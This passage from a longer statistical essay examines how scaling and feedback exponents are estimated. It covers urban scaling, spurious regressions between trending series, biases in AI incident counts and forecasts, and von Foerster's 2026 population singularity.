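Market value is a noisy measure of how much data a company holds, so the exponent relating breaches to data held may be higher than the 0.6 estimated from market value.

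### Crime and output in cities

Researchers have applied these methods most extensively to cities, where C is population. In 2007, Luís Bettencourt and colleagues argued that many urban quantities follow power laws of population. *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (Depersin and Barthelemy, 2017) quotes the 2007 exponents as 1.16 for serious crime, 1.27 for new patents and 1.13 to 1.26 for economic output. With an exponent of 1.16, a city twice as large has 12 per cent more serious crime per person. The usual explanation is that the number of possible contacts between people grows as the square of population.

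Leitão and colleagues tested the general claim by fitting five models to each of 15 datasets. The models share the same power law for the average but make different assumptions about the scatter. One is equivalent to least squares on logs. Another assigns each patent or death to a person, with a probability that depends on the size of that person's city, and gives the same exponent as a Poisson fit. A third uses a bell curve whose variance is proportional to the mean, and the last two estimate from the data how variance grows with the mean.

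They then compared each model with a version that fixed the exponent at 1, using a criterion that favors higher likelihood and fewer parameters. They counted an improvement of more than 6 points as strong evidence against linearity. On the same criterion, the Poisson fit to the invented data is 31 points better than a linear fit.

| Dataset | Exponent from least squares on logs | Range over the five models | Verdict |
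|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output, US | 1.11 ± 0.03 | 1.11–1.14 | superlinear |
| Economic output, large cities in OECD countries | 1.12 ± 0.06 | 1.05–1.13 | superlinear |
| Economic output, Brazil | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 1.04–2.00 | superlinear |
| Income, UK | 0.97 ± 0.04 | 0.97–1.07 | linear |
| Patents, UK | 0.99 ± 0.12 | 0.96–1.07 | linear |
| Patents, large cities in OECD countries | 1.29 ± 0.27 | 1.08–1.29 | linear |
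| Cinema visits, EU | 1.46 ± 0.19 | 1.00–1.46 | inconclusive |
| AIDS deaths, Brazil | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.61–1.13 | sublinear |
| Deaths from external causes, Brazil | 1.03 ± 0.01 | 1.01–1.04 | inconclusive |

The paper describes the ± figures as 95% intervals in one place and as standard deviations in another, so the true 95% intervals may be about twice as wide. Of the 15 datasets, four were linear, four superlinear, three sublinear and four inconclusive.

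The claim about economic output held in all three places, but the claim about patents did not. The least-squares estimate for patents in OECD cities is close to the 1.27 reported in 2007, but it is so imprecise that the model with the exponent fixed at 1 scored better on the criterion. None of the datasets covers crime, so the exponent of 1.16 is untested here. The closest dataset covers deaths from external causes, which include homicides, accidents and suicides, and its exponent is barely above 1.

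These conclusions are relative, because only three datasets had scatter compatible with any of the five models. The Poisson-like model was never the best. The counts for large cities varied far more than this model allows, which is a good reason not to trust an ordinary Poisson standard error.

The largest disagreements between the estimated exponents come from how the methods weight the units. Half of Brazil's people live in the 201 largest of its 5,565 municipalities. Least squares on logs mostly fits the thousands of small municipalities, while the Poisson-like model mostly fits the few large ones. For AIDS deaths, least squares gives an exponent of 0.74 and the Poisson-like model gives 1.04.

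Excluding zero counts probably explains part of this gap. To treat all the models alike, Leitão and colleagues left out every place with a count of zero, and only 1,812 Brazilian municipalities had any AIDS deaths. A village that averages one death every ten years enters the data only in a year when somebody dies, and its death rate that year is far above its long-run average. The "sublinear" result for AIDS is therefore weak evidence about the disease.

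### Where a city ends

The exponent for cities also depends on how their boundaries are drawn. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) built more than 20,000 versions of the urban map of England and Wales. They joined neighboring wards above a chosen population density, then added areas from which at least a chosen share of workers commuted. They varied both thresholds and the minimum city size.

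Income was proportional to population on all of these maps, contrary to the 2007 claim. The exponent for patents depended on the city boundaries and the minimum population. It was significantly above 1 for cities of more than 10,000 people, but not significantly different from 1 for cities of more than 50,000. Some places with more than 180,000 people had no patents in over ten years, while Cambridge had far more than expected for its size.

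The definition of a city can even reverse a result. Depersin and Barthelemy cite a study of French cities in which manufacturing jobs grew superlinearly with population when cities were defined as built-up areas, and sublinearly when they were defined as metropolitan areas.

Boundaries can produce such shifts in two ways. If a boundary is drawn tightly around a city center, the crime count includes crimes against commuters but the population excludes the commuters themselves, which inflates the crime rate, most of all in cities that draw many commuters. A boundary drawn too widely can merge separate cities. If four equal cities each have a risk of C^1.5 and do not affect one another, treating them as one multiplies both population and risk by four, so comparing one city with the merged group gives an exponent of 1 instead of 1.5. The same problem arises for companies, where an analyst has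 to decide whether to count a subsidiary as a separate unit.

England and Wales may also be unusual. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (Hatna, 2017) used the same method to draw city boundaries in England and Wales and in the United States. Income again scaled linearly with population in England and Wales, but in the US it had an exponent of 1.04, which rose to 1.06 without places of fewer than 30,000 people and to 1.08 with official US metropolitan units. An exponent of 1.04 means only 3 per cent more income per person in a city twice as large. Cities near London tend to be rich whatever their size, so location may matter more than population in England and Wales.

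He also found superlinear results in England and Wales, such as an exponent of 1.09 for the number of people working in finance, but that result became linear or inconclusive at most of the higher size cutoffs. Least squares on logs and the method of Leitão and colleagues mostly agreed, and he writes that using least squares alone would not have changed his conclusions. For these data, the choice of country and boundary mattered more than the choice of estimator.

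### The growth of a single city

Even a precise exponent from a comparison of cities may not describe what happens when one city grows. Suppose crime in every city stays proportional to population as the city grows, but for historical reasons a city twice as large as another has a 10 per cent higher crime rate. The exponent is then 1.14 across cities but 1 within each city.

Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, give a general relation in which the exponent across units equals the average exponent within them plus two correction terms. One correction is the slope of log A on log C, which is positive if larger units start from a higher baseline. The other arises when exponents differ between units. The exponent across units matches the average within them only if both corrections are zero or they cancel.

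Their data on the built-up area of 19 cities show the difference. Across cities, area increased as roughly the 0.5 to 0.7 power of population, as if cities became denser as they grew. Within each city, area grew in proportion to population, though in some cities the slope changed at a certain date.

Traffic delays show a larger difference in the same direction. Depersin and Barthelemy studied 101 US cities from 1982 to 2014, measuring size by the number of car commuters. Across cities in 2014, total delay increased as size to the power 1.23, with an error of 0.03. Pooling all cities and years gave an exponent of 1.36, with an error of 0.01. The pooled estimate looks very precise because the fit treats 3,333 observations of the same 101 cities as independent.

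Few cities followed that curve. In 31 cities, delay followed a single power law in the number of commuters, but the exponents averaged 2.46 and only two were below 1.5. About 40 per cent of the cities had two phases, with average exponents of 5.35 before the break and 1.32 after it. The rest had no common pattern. Cities with the same number of commuters could also have different delays and trends, so size alone did not determine how delay changed next.

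The higher exponents don't prove that each added commuter causes so much delay. Within one city, the exponent is roughly the growth rate of total delay divided by the growth rate of commuters. If commuters increase by 1 per cent a year and delay per commuter by 1.5 per cent because people drive farther, the exponent is about 2.5 even if the added commuters slow nobody down. In Birmingham, Alabama, delay per commuter and distance driven per commuter both stopped rising in 1998.

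Wages are an even clearer case. Marquis and Barthelemy report an exponent of 1.13 ± 0.02 across 363 US metropolitan areas in 2006, but an average exponent of 4 to 5 within individual areas from 1969 to 2015. Anything that raises wages everywhere, such as new technology, increases the exponent within cities but doesn't change the exponent across them.

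## Fitting the risk exponent when risk and capability both trend upward

As with traffic delays in a single city, an exponent fitted over time is roughly the ratio of two growth rates. For two exponential trends it is exactly that ratio. Suppose capability is C₀e^(gt) and risk is R₀e^(rt). Solving the first formula for t and substituting it into the second gives

R = R₀ (C/C₀)^(r/g)

A regression of log R on log C therefore returns α = r/g, whether or not capability has any effect on risk. In the invented data, capability doubles once a year and incidents double about 1.51 times a year, so α is 1.51. The same regression on the balance of a savings account that pays 5 per cent interest would give an α of 0.07 over the same five years. Treating the ratio as an effect of capability assumes that risk would have stayed flat if capability had, and the two trends provide no evidence for or against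 that assumption.

### Regressions between unrelated series

Growth rates in real data vary from year to year, but the usual significance test may still fail to separate real relations from coincidences. The test assumes that each year's departure from the fitted line is independent of the year before. Many series break this assumption because each value depends on earlier ones. The simplest example is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step.

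Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated unrelated random walks of 50 values and regressed one on another. At the 5 per cent level, a valid test would give a significant result in about 5 of every 100 cases, but the usual test did so in 76. They also tried several unrelated explanatory series at once, random walks with added noise, and regressions on the changes between successive values instead of the values themselves.

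| Percentage of 100 simulations with a "significant" relation | 1 unrelated series | 3 unrelated series | 5 unrelated series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks, values | 76 | 93 | 96 |
| Random walks, changes | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Random walks with noise, values | 64 | 82 | 90 |
| Random walks with noise, changes | 8 | 7 | 13 |

In another 100 pairs of random walks, the slope was on average 4.5 standard errors from zero, when it should have been 0.8. Granger and Newbold calculated that a slope between such series would need to be 11.2 standard errors from zero, instead of about 2, to count as significant.

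Longer series don't solve the problem. The statistician Udny Yule ran similar regressions in 1926 on random walks made by flipping coins, and Estima, which makes statistical software, notes in its documentation that the ratio of slope to standard error does not settle toward zero as the series lengthens. These random walks had no built-in trend, but capability and incident counts usually have one, which makes a false relation even more likely.

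The residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line, often give a warning that the fit is misleading. The Durbin-Watson statistic is near 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and near 0 when each one resembles the last. It averaged 0.32 in the regressions of one random walk on another. Granger and Newbold conclude that a low value means the equation is wrong, however high its R².

### What the remedies cost in a short series

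Granger and Newbold recommend differencing as a remedy, which means regressing changes on changes. They cite a regression of UK consumption on the money stock and one other variable for 1947 to 1962. Its R² was 0.99 using values and −0.03 using changes (R² can be slightly negative when corrected for the number of variables).

For a risk exponent, differencing means regressing the yearly change in log R on the yearly change in log C, with a constant term. The constant absorbs any steady growth in incidents unrelated to capability. The estimate of α then depends only on whether incidents grew faster in the years when capability grew faster. The invented data can't be used to estimate α this way because capability doubles every year. Without the constant, the regression again gives an α of 1.51, which is still only the ratio of the average growth rates.

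Even when growth varies, ten or twenty years of data are too few to estimate α precisely. Suppose the yearly change in log C has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the yearly change in log R has additional noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Chance would produce about that much noise with 50 incidents a year. The 95% interval for α is then about ±1.0 with twenty yearly values and ±1.6 with ten, so an estimate of 1.5 from ten years of data would be compatible with no effect.

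Differencing also magnifies the effect of measurement error, because it removes the trend that made capability vary widely. In this example, a random error of 5 per cent in each year's capability would shrink the estimate of α by a third. Granger and Newbold did not think differencing would work in every case, and suggested fitting both values and changes and interpreting the results together.

A regression on values can be valid if the two series are cointegrated, meaning that each wanders without limit but a fixed combination of them, here log R − α log C, keeps returning to the same level. The standard test fits the line and then checks whether the residuals tend to move back toward zero. With twenty values, the test statistic has to be below about −3.7, rather than the usual −2, because the fitted line is the one that makes the residuals look most stable. If the combination moves 30 per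 cent of the way back to its level each year, the statistic will typically be around −2, so the test will usually fail to detect a real relation.

The test can also pass when risk and capability are unrelated. If each follows its own exponential trend with independent noise, the residuals are still stationary. Adding the calendar year to the regression guards against this, but α is then estimated only from departures from the trends, so its interval widens much as it does with differencing.

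To allow for delayed effects, one can regress this year's log R on last year's log R and on log C in both years. The long-run α is then the sum of the two capability coefficients divided by 1 minus the coefficient on last year's risk. A ten-year series gives only nine usable observations for estimating four numbers, and the division makes the estimate of α unstable. If the capability coefficients sum to 0.3, α is 1 when the coefficient on last year's risk is 0.7, 1.5 when it is 0.8, and 3 when it is 0.9. Steady trends also can't show how long the delay is. In the invented data, pairing each year's incidents with the previous year's capability changes the constant A but leaves α at 1.51.

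Another option is to keep the regression on values and enlarge its standard error to allow for correlated noise. If the correlation between successive residuals is 0.8, the true standard error is about three times the usual one, as if twenty points were only two. Short series tend to underestimate this correlation. With twenty points, a true value of 0.8 tends to produce an estimate near 0.5, which would enlarge the standard error only 1.8 times. The correction also fails for random walks, because their noise never dies away. Even when it works, it gives the uncertainty of a ratio of growth rates, which may not reflect a causal relationship.

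### Growth in reporting

Even if capability causes incidents, the recorded count can also grow for other reasons, such as people reporting a larger share of them. If incidents grow as C^α and the reported share grows as C^b, recorded incidents grow as C^(α + b), and a fit returns α + b instead of α.

If the reported share rises by 19 per cent with each doubling of capability, the exponent b is the base-2 logarithm of 1.19, or 0.25, and α falls from 1.51 to 1.26. The table assumes a share of 30 per cent in the first year.

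| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 3 | 9 | 24 | 70 | 200 |
| Share reported | 30% | 36% | 42% | 51% | 60% |
| All incidents | 10 | 25 | 56 | 138 | 332 |

The increase in reporting would be hard to notice in any one year, but it accounts for half of the amount by which α exceeds 1. If the reported share rises by 10 to 30 per cent per doubling, α is between 1.13 and 1.37. This uncertainty is in addition to the statistical error.

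Better reporting can't raise the count forever, because the reported share can't exceed 100 per cent. Starting from 30 per cent, the share could grow at this rate for only about seven doublings. Starting from 1 per cent, it could grow for 26.

A sudden change in how cases are collected has a similar effect. If a new method doubled the counts in years four and five of the invented data, correcting for it would reduce α from 1.51 to 1.21.

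### Growth in exposure

Exposure is the number of systems in use. If it grows by 50 per cent with each doubling of capability, it contributes 0.58 to the fitted exponent, and the α for incidents per system is 0.92 instead of 1.51. Correcting for reporting as well lowers it to 0.67. The same five counts are then compatible with total risk growing faster than capability and risk per system growing more slowly than capability.

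Whether to remove exposure depends on the question. If more capable systems attract more users, wider use is one way capability raises total risk, so removing exposure would leave out part of capability's effect. If use grew because prices fell, keeping exposure in would attribute the effect of lower prices to capability.

In a Poisson fit, the correction adds the logarithms of exposure and of the reported share to the logarithm of the expected count, with their coefficients fixed at 1. Estimating those coefficients from the data would put several rising series into one regression, which is where Granger and Newbold found the most false positives. Exposure and the reported share therefore need to be measured from outside sources, such as surveys or sales figures.

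### Two counts of AI incidents

The two main sources on AI incidents depend on public reports. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors review submissions drawn from journalism and academic work. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. It recorded 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Coverage is skewed toward English-language media and prominent cases.

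The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor with a much wider reach. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events. Language models then classify the AI-related events as incidents, as hazards (which could plausibly have led to harm) or as neither. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. That average corresponds to about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times the other database's count for 2025.

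Both sources have changed how they find cases. The OECD switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024. Until it finishes reclassifying the earlier records, the series may contain an artificial break.

Counts in the AI Incident Database depend heavily on what its editors look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new entries from May to July 2026, up from 109 from February to April (AI Incident Database, 2026) and 108, by Atherton's count, from November to January. The increase may not mean that incidents are accelerating, because at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, where Atherton noticed manipulated election videos and then searched earlier local coverage. Six of those 15 date from 2025, so the 2026 search raised the 2025 total. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

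Totals for past years therefore keep changing. TechRound (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025, 16 fewer than Stanford HAI's figure from the same database. Delayed entries cause undercounts in the latest years, although a recent increase in search effort can inflate those counts.

Two other figures suggest that incidents may have grown more slowly than the counts. The OECD notes on its monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share corrects only roughly for media attention, because news about AI investment and new products also enlarges the total. Stanford HAI reports a survey in which the share of organizations with AI incidents was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, but among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The survey supports some growth in frequency, though it covers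 businesses and would miss most scams against individuals.

### A forecast for 2030

A forecast published in January 2026, which began as a hackathon project, projected a 6- to 11-fold rise in recorded AI incidents by 2030. It used a Poisson regression fitted to yearly totals from the AI Incident Database. The logarithm of the expected count depended on the calendar year, with a change of slope in 2021, and recent years received extra weight in the fit. The output was also adjusted to prevent implausible declines. A second model divided each year's total among seven kinds of risk. Neither model includes capability, so the forecast contains no estimate of α.

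The median projection rises about 45 per cent a year, from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030. The 90 per cent interval for 2030 runs from roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The multiples of 6 and 11 come from dividing those limits by 215, which the creators describe as a 2025 figure but list elsewhere as the total for 2024. The range is 4- to 8-fold relative to their own median for 2025, and about 3.5- to 7-fold relative to the 362 incidents in Stanford HAI's later count.

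The model was tested by predicting each year from 2022 to 2024 with data from earlier years. Its predictions were compared with those of a simple rule that scales the average of the previous three years by recent growth.

| Year | Model's prediction | Actual count | Model's error | Simple rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 11 | 55 |

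The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for the simple rule. But the rule was closer in two of the three years, so the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024. The test was also easier than a real forecast. The change of slope was set at 2021 after the data showed counts rising from about that year, so even the prediction for 2022 benefited from hindsight.

Their evidence for the 90 per cent interval is weaker still. They widened or narrowed it until it covered the actual counts in all three years, so that coverage is no evidence of accuracy. Even without this adjustment, an interval that was right only 70 per cent of the time would cover all three years about a third of the time, assuming the years were independent. All the tests used one-year forecasts, whereas the headline forecast is for five years ahead.

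The first new count, Stanford HAI's 362 incidents for 2025, was above the model's median projection of 302, even though the model had part of that year's data. Later additions to the database explain some of the gap, since they also raised the 2024 total from 215 to 233. But growth from 2024 to 2025 was still faster than forecast, at 55 per cent in the later counts compared with 40 per cent in the forecast. Extending 55 per cent growth to 2030 gives about 3,300 incidents, well above the top of the interval, while 45 per cent growth from the same 362 gives about 2,300.

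The forecast's details are uncertain too. In its data, misinformation incidents rose from 40 in 2024 to 64 in 2025 and discrimination incidents rose from 26 to 37, but TIME reports that both kinds decreased in 2025. The two analyses may have sorted incidents differently or covered different parts of the year. The forecast's creators acknowledge that they project recorded incidents, not all harm, and that one person compiled half of the reports.

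### What the counts imply about α

Estimating α from the growth in incidents requires a capability series. The rise from 233 to 362 incidents is 0.64 of a doubling. If capability doubled once during the year, α is 0.64. If it doubled three times, α is 0.21, and if it grew by 20 per cent, α is 2.4. Measures of AI capability grow at very different rates, so an analyst could present the same incident counts as evidence of sublinear or strongly superlinear risk.

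If reporting and exposure both grew along with capability, the fitted value is an upper limit on the α for incidents per system. If capability doubles once a year, correcting for a 19 per cent annual rise in the share of incidents reported would lower the estimate from 0.64 to 0.38. Also correcting for 30 per cent annual growth in the number of systems in use would lower it to about zero. Growing oversight would make the fitted value too low, so without a measure of oversight we can't be sure that it is an upper limit.

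Comparing kinds of incident is more informative because any growth in reporting and exposure they share cancels out. TIME reports that malicious uses of AI, such as scams and disinformation, have increased eightfold since 2022, while the total in the AI Incident Database has increased nearly fourfold. If capability doubled every year from 2022 to 2025, α would be about 0.4 higher for malicious uses than for all incidents. This estimate assumes that the share of incidents reported and the number of systems involved grew equally fast for both, which is doubtful when editors search specifically for manipulated videos. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) compares shares of coverage across 14 themes, which can reveal shifts between risks but not the growth of risk as a whole.

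Better measurement of reporting would help more than a better regression. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), Sean McGregor, who heads the organization behind the AI Incident Database, called for "nowcasting" measures, which estimate the current number of incidents before all the reports have arrived. Avanzi and colleagues did this for data breaches.

The overlap between two databases could also provide an estimate of the reported share. Suppose one database contains 300 incidents from a given year, another contains 200, and 60 appear in both. The first then contains 30 per cent of the incidents in the second. If inclusion in one database is independent of inclusion in the other, the first contains about 30 per cent of all incidents, so the total is about 1,000. Databases that draw on the same news stories are not independent, so this method would overestimate the share. However,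 α depends only on how the share changes with capability, so overestimating the share by the same percentage every year would change the constant A but not α.

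## Fitting a feedback exponent to a single growth curve

Estimating the feedback exponent p requires only one data series, because p relates a quantity's growth to its own level, whereas estimating the risk exponent α requires one series for risk and another for capability. If p is above 1, the fit also gives a critical time, but small errors in p can shift that time by centuries.

### From the exponent to the critical time

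The growth equation dX/dt = kX^p gives the time that each small increase in X takes. Adding up these times from the present level to infinity gives, for p above 1,

t_c − t = ∫ dX / (kX^p) = X^(1−p) / ((p − 1)k)

The present growth rate g is dX/dt divided by X, or kX^(p−1). Substituting it removes both k and X:

t_c − t = 1 / ((p − 1)g)

The full curve, starting from a level X₀ and a growth rate g₀ at time 0, is

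X(t) = X₀ / (1 − (p − 1)g₀t)^(1/(p−1))

The table applies these formulas to a quantity that now grows by 2 per cent a year.

| p | Years until t_c | Growth rate after X has risen tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 6.3% |
| 1.1 | 500 | 2.5% |
| 1.01 | 5,000 | 2.05% |
| 1 | never | 2% |

If the estimated exponent is 1.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1 to 1.9, the critical time could be anywhere from 56 to 500 years away. If the interval includes 1, the critical time has no upper bound. Errors in the growth rate matter less. A rate of 1.8 per cent instead of 2 per cent increases the time remaining by 11 per cent.

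The last column shows why low values of p are hard to measure. To distinguish 1.1 from 1, an analyst has to detect the growth rate rising from 2 to 2.5 per cent while the quantity grows tenfold.

### Noise in the process and noise in the measurement

One way to estimate p is to regress the logarithm of the growth rate on the logarithm of the level. Because log g = log k + (p − 1) log X, the slope is p − 1. The average growth rate between successive values X₁ and X₂ is log(X₂/X₁) divided by the time between them. Another way is to fit the solved curve directly to the observed levels, with X₀, g₀ and p all adjustable.

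The two methods assume different kinds of noise. Regression on growth rates suits process noise, which changes the quantity itself, because each interval starts from the level the population actually reached. If a plague kills a third of a population, later growth starts from the lower level and, with p above 1, is also slower, so the critical time comes later. Measurement noise affects only the record, as when a census misses a third of the people, and has no effect on later growth. Fitting the solved curve suits this kind of noise because it assumes that the true values lie exactly on a smooth path.

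Both methods give misleading estimates when the data contain the wrong kind of noise. Errors of 1 per cent in two successive yearly counts produce an error of about 1.4 percentage points in the growth rate between them, which makes a growth rate of 2 per cent hard to detect. Measuring growth over ten-year intervals reduces this error to 0.14 points. An overcount also makes the growth that follows it look too slow, so a regression on the level at the start of each interval underestimates p. Using the average of the log levels at the start and end of each interval removes most of this bias.

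When we fit a solved curve to a series with process noise, a single plague leaves many later points below the curve. Neighboring residuals are therefore correlated, and the usual standard error is much too small, as it was in the regressions between random walks.

For the incident counts in the invented data, regressing growth rates on levels gives a p of 1.00, which means exponential growth. A rough calculation of the chance variation in such small counts gives a standard error of about 0.18 and a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.35. If p is 1.35, the modeled count becomes infinite within three years of the last observation, but if p is 1 or below, it always stays finite.

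### The population forecast for November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted the solved curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Most animals compete for food and space, so their growth slows as they become more crowded. The three researchers supposed that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate, which might make a larger population grow faster. They obtained

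N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a p of 2.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The critical time, 2026.87, is 13 November 2026, which they gave with an error of 5.5 years. The data typically differed from the curve by 7 per cent.

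TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. He and his colleagues wanted population control and proposed keeping the average family to just above two children.

The formula did well for three decades. The table compares it with the years in which the population reached each successive billion, according to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001).

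| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula at mid-year (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 2026 | 8.2–8.3 | 480 |

Until about 1990 there were more people than the formula predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Papers on World Population*. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population fell behind it from around 1993. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms still has population ahead in 1994. The gap was so small in those years that the date when population fell behind depends on which population estimates one uses.

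About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date passed. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion for 1 July and growth of 0.83 per cent a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month.

The forecast failed because the growth rate stopped rising with population. Johansen and Sornette put its peak at 2.1 per cent in 1970, while Hüsler and Sornette put it in 1964. At 8.3 billion people, the formula implies growth of 4.4 per cent a year, about five times the actual rate. Growth slowed mainly because families became smaller. The average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, as a German demographer explains in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

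The population could not have kept following the curve in any case, because human biology limits the birth rate. Countries with very high birth rates have about five births a year for every 100 people, so even with no deaths, a population could grow by only about 5 per cent a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from 2007 onward.

An exponential model (p = 1) would have come within 3 per cent of the actual population in November 2026, although UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) attributes the prediction's failure to an assumption of exponential growth. Von Foerster's formula gave a growth rate of 1.5 per cent a year for 1960, and three billion people growing at that constant rate would have become 8.1 billion by November 2026. The close match is partly luck, because actual growth was faster than 1.5 per cent for decades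 and then slower.

### A mechanism for p = 2

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism that leads to the same exponent. He studied population over the last million years and found, in Ord's summary, that its growth rate was roughly proportional to its size.

In the simplest version of Kremer's model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use every invention. The growth rate of technology, T, is then proportional to the population, N. Before modern times, better technology increased population rather than incomes, so N was proportional to some power of T. The growth rate of population is therefore also proportional to N, and p is 2.

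Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, which is also their order by size. This evidence doesn't depend on the shape of one curve, but there are very few cases, and the regions differed in many ways besides population.

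In Kremer's account, population growth slows once incomes are well above subsistence, because richer parents have fewer children. The link from technology to population then breaks, though the link from population to technology may continue. A curve fitted to population alone can't show which link will break or when.

Feedback through a second variable can also produce a critical time, even if neither variable would have one alone. In Hüsler and Sornette's example, population grows exponentially if technology is constant, and technology grows exponentially if population is constant. When each speeds up the other, both reach infinity on the same date, and p for population is again 2.

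### Many exponents from one history

Johansen and Sornette could not rely on fitting the critical time t_c and p together because the fit is "highly degenerate", meaning that very different combinations of parameters match the data almost equally well. A later t_c makes the curve less steep near the end of the data, and a lower p compensates by making it steeper.

Published fits to world population show how widely these combinations can differ. Von Foerster's has a p of 2.0 and a critical time in 2026. *End of the world in 2026?* (rf.mokslasplius.lt) gives another reasonably good fit, with a p of 1.85 and a critical time around 2100. Johansen and Sornette, with t_c free and data up to 1998, obtained a p of 1.5 and a critical time in 2078. Hüsler and Sornette, using only the years from 1850 to 1965, obtained a p of about 3. Some of this spread comes from different periods and methods, but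 quoting any one of these values with its standard error would greatly understate the uncertainty.

Fixing t_c removes the degeneracy. For a given critical time, log X plotted against log(t_c − t) is a straight line with slope −1/(p − 1), so linear regression gives a single answer. Johansen and Sornette did this with t_c set to 2030, 2040 and 2050. Later dates fit recent population better and early population worse. The resulting p is valid only if the assumed date is right, so its standard error leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, which is t_c itself.

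An analyst can account for that uncertainty by repeating the fit for many values of t_c and recording the highest likelihood for each. The usual 95% interval for t_c contains every date whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best. For a short or noisy series, this interval often has no upper limit, which means the data are also compatible with exponential growth.

Johansen and Sornette instead added oscillations to the curve, which gave a critical time t_c of 2052 ± 10. They found similar dates in world economic output and stock indices and took the agreement as support. But population, output and stock prices depend on one another, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be. Their fit with t_c in 2078 gives about 12 billion people in 2026, nearly 50 per cent too many.

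Both papers argue that a critical time should be read as a sign of an approaching change of regime, not as a date when anything becomes infinite. Population growth did slow, as this reading requires, but its rate peaked about 80 years before 2052. Johansen and Sornette note that 80 years is only 4 per cent of the period they studied, though it is longer than most lives. A forecast that growth will slow sometime before a given date, perhaps 80 years before, is of little practical use.

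Hüsler and Sornette found that, for atmospheric carbon dioxide, an exponential plus a constant background level fitted about as well as a curve with a critical time, both from 1850 to 1954 and from 1959 to 2009. The exponential's fitted growth rate rose from 0.66 per cent a year in the earlier period to 1.6 per cent in the later one, which suggests a p above 1. However, the earlier data come from ice cores and the later data from air samples, so this evidence depends on comparing two kinds of measurement.

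### A growth curve with random shocks

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, David Roodman (2026) builds process noise into a model of world economic output. He treats output estimates going back to 10,000 BCE or earlier as one path of a random process in which output affects its own growth and shocks carry forward. Given the output at one date, the model assigns probabilities to every possible output at the next date, however long the gap. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities, and no observation has to lie near a fixed curve.

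This method produces a range of critical times instead of one. Roodman finds that an explosion in output is nearly inevitable, with a median date of 2047. He contrasts this with the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less, and concludes that the world economy may be less stable than it has appeared over the last two centuries.

Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distributions the model predicts. If those distributions had the right width, only about a fifth would fall there. The model therefore seems to allow for larger shocks than the record contains, perhaps because many ancient figures are smooth guesses rather than measurements. In that case, good agreement with them is weak evidence that feedback worked this way.

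The formula for the critical time provides another check. In 2020, when Roodman published *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an account for general readers, the model's date of 2047 was 27 years away. Without shocks, reaching the critical time in 27 years requires current growth of 3.7 per cent a year if p is 2, and 7.4 per cent if p is 1.5. World output has recently grown by 3 to 4 per cent a year, so unless p is close to 2, the model's date depends on growth jumping back to a long-run curve that the economy has fallen below.

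The model also predicts growth from the level of output alone. If growth has slowed for a reason that didn't exist in earlier millennia, such as a falling birth rate, the model can account for the slowdown only as random variation.

### Epidemics and the trouble with cumulative counts

Epidemiologists use the same equation for curves that usually grow more slowly than an exponential. In 2016, Cécile Viboud, Lone Simonsen and Gerardo Chowell introduced the generalized-growth model, in which X is the cumulative number of cases, and fitted it to the early phase of 20 outbreaks. The exponent was above 0.9 for the 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco and for smallpox in Khulna, Bangladesh, in 1972. In the districts with the largest outbreaks of the West African Ebola epidemic, it averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.14 to 0.97.

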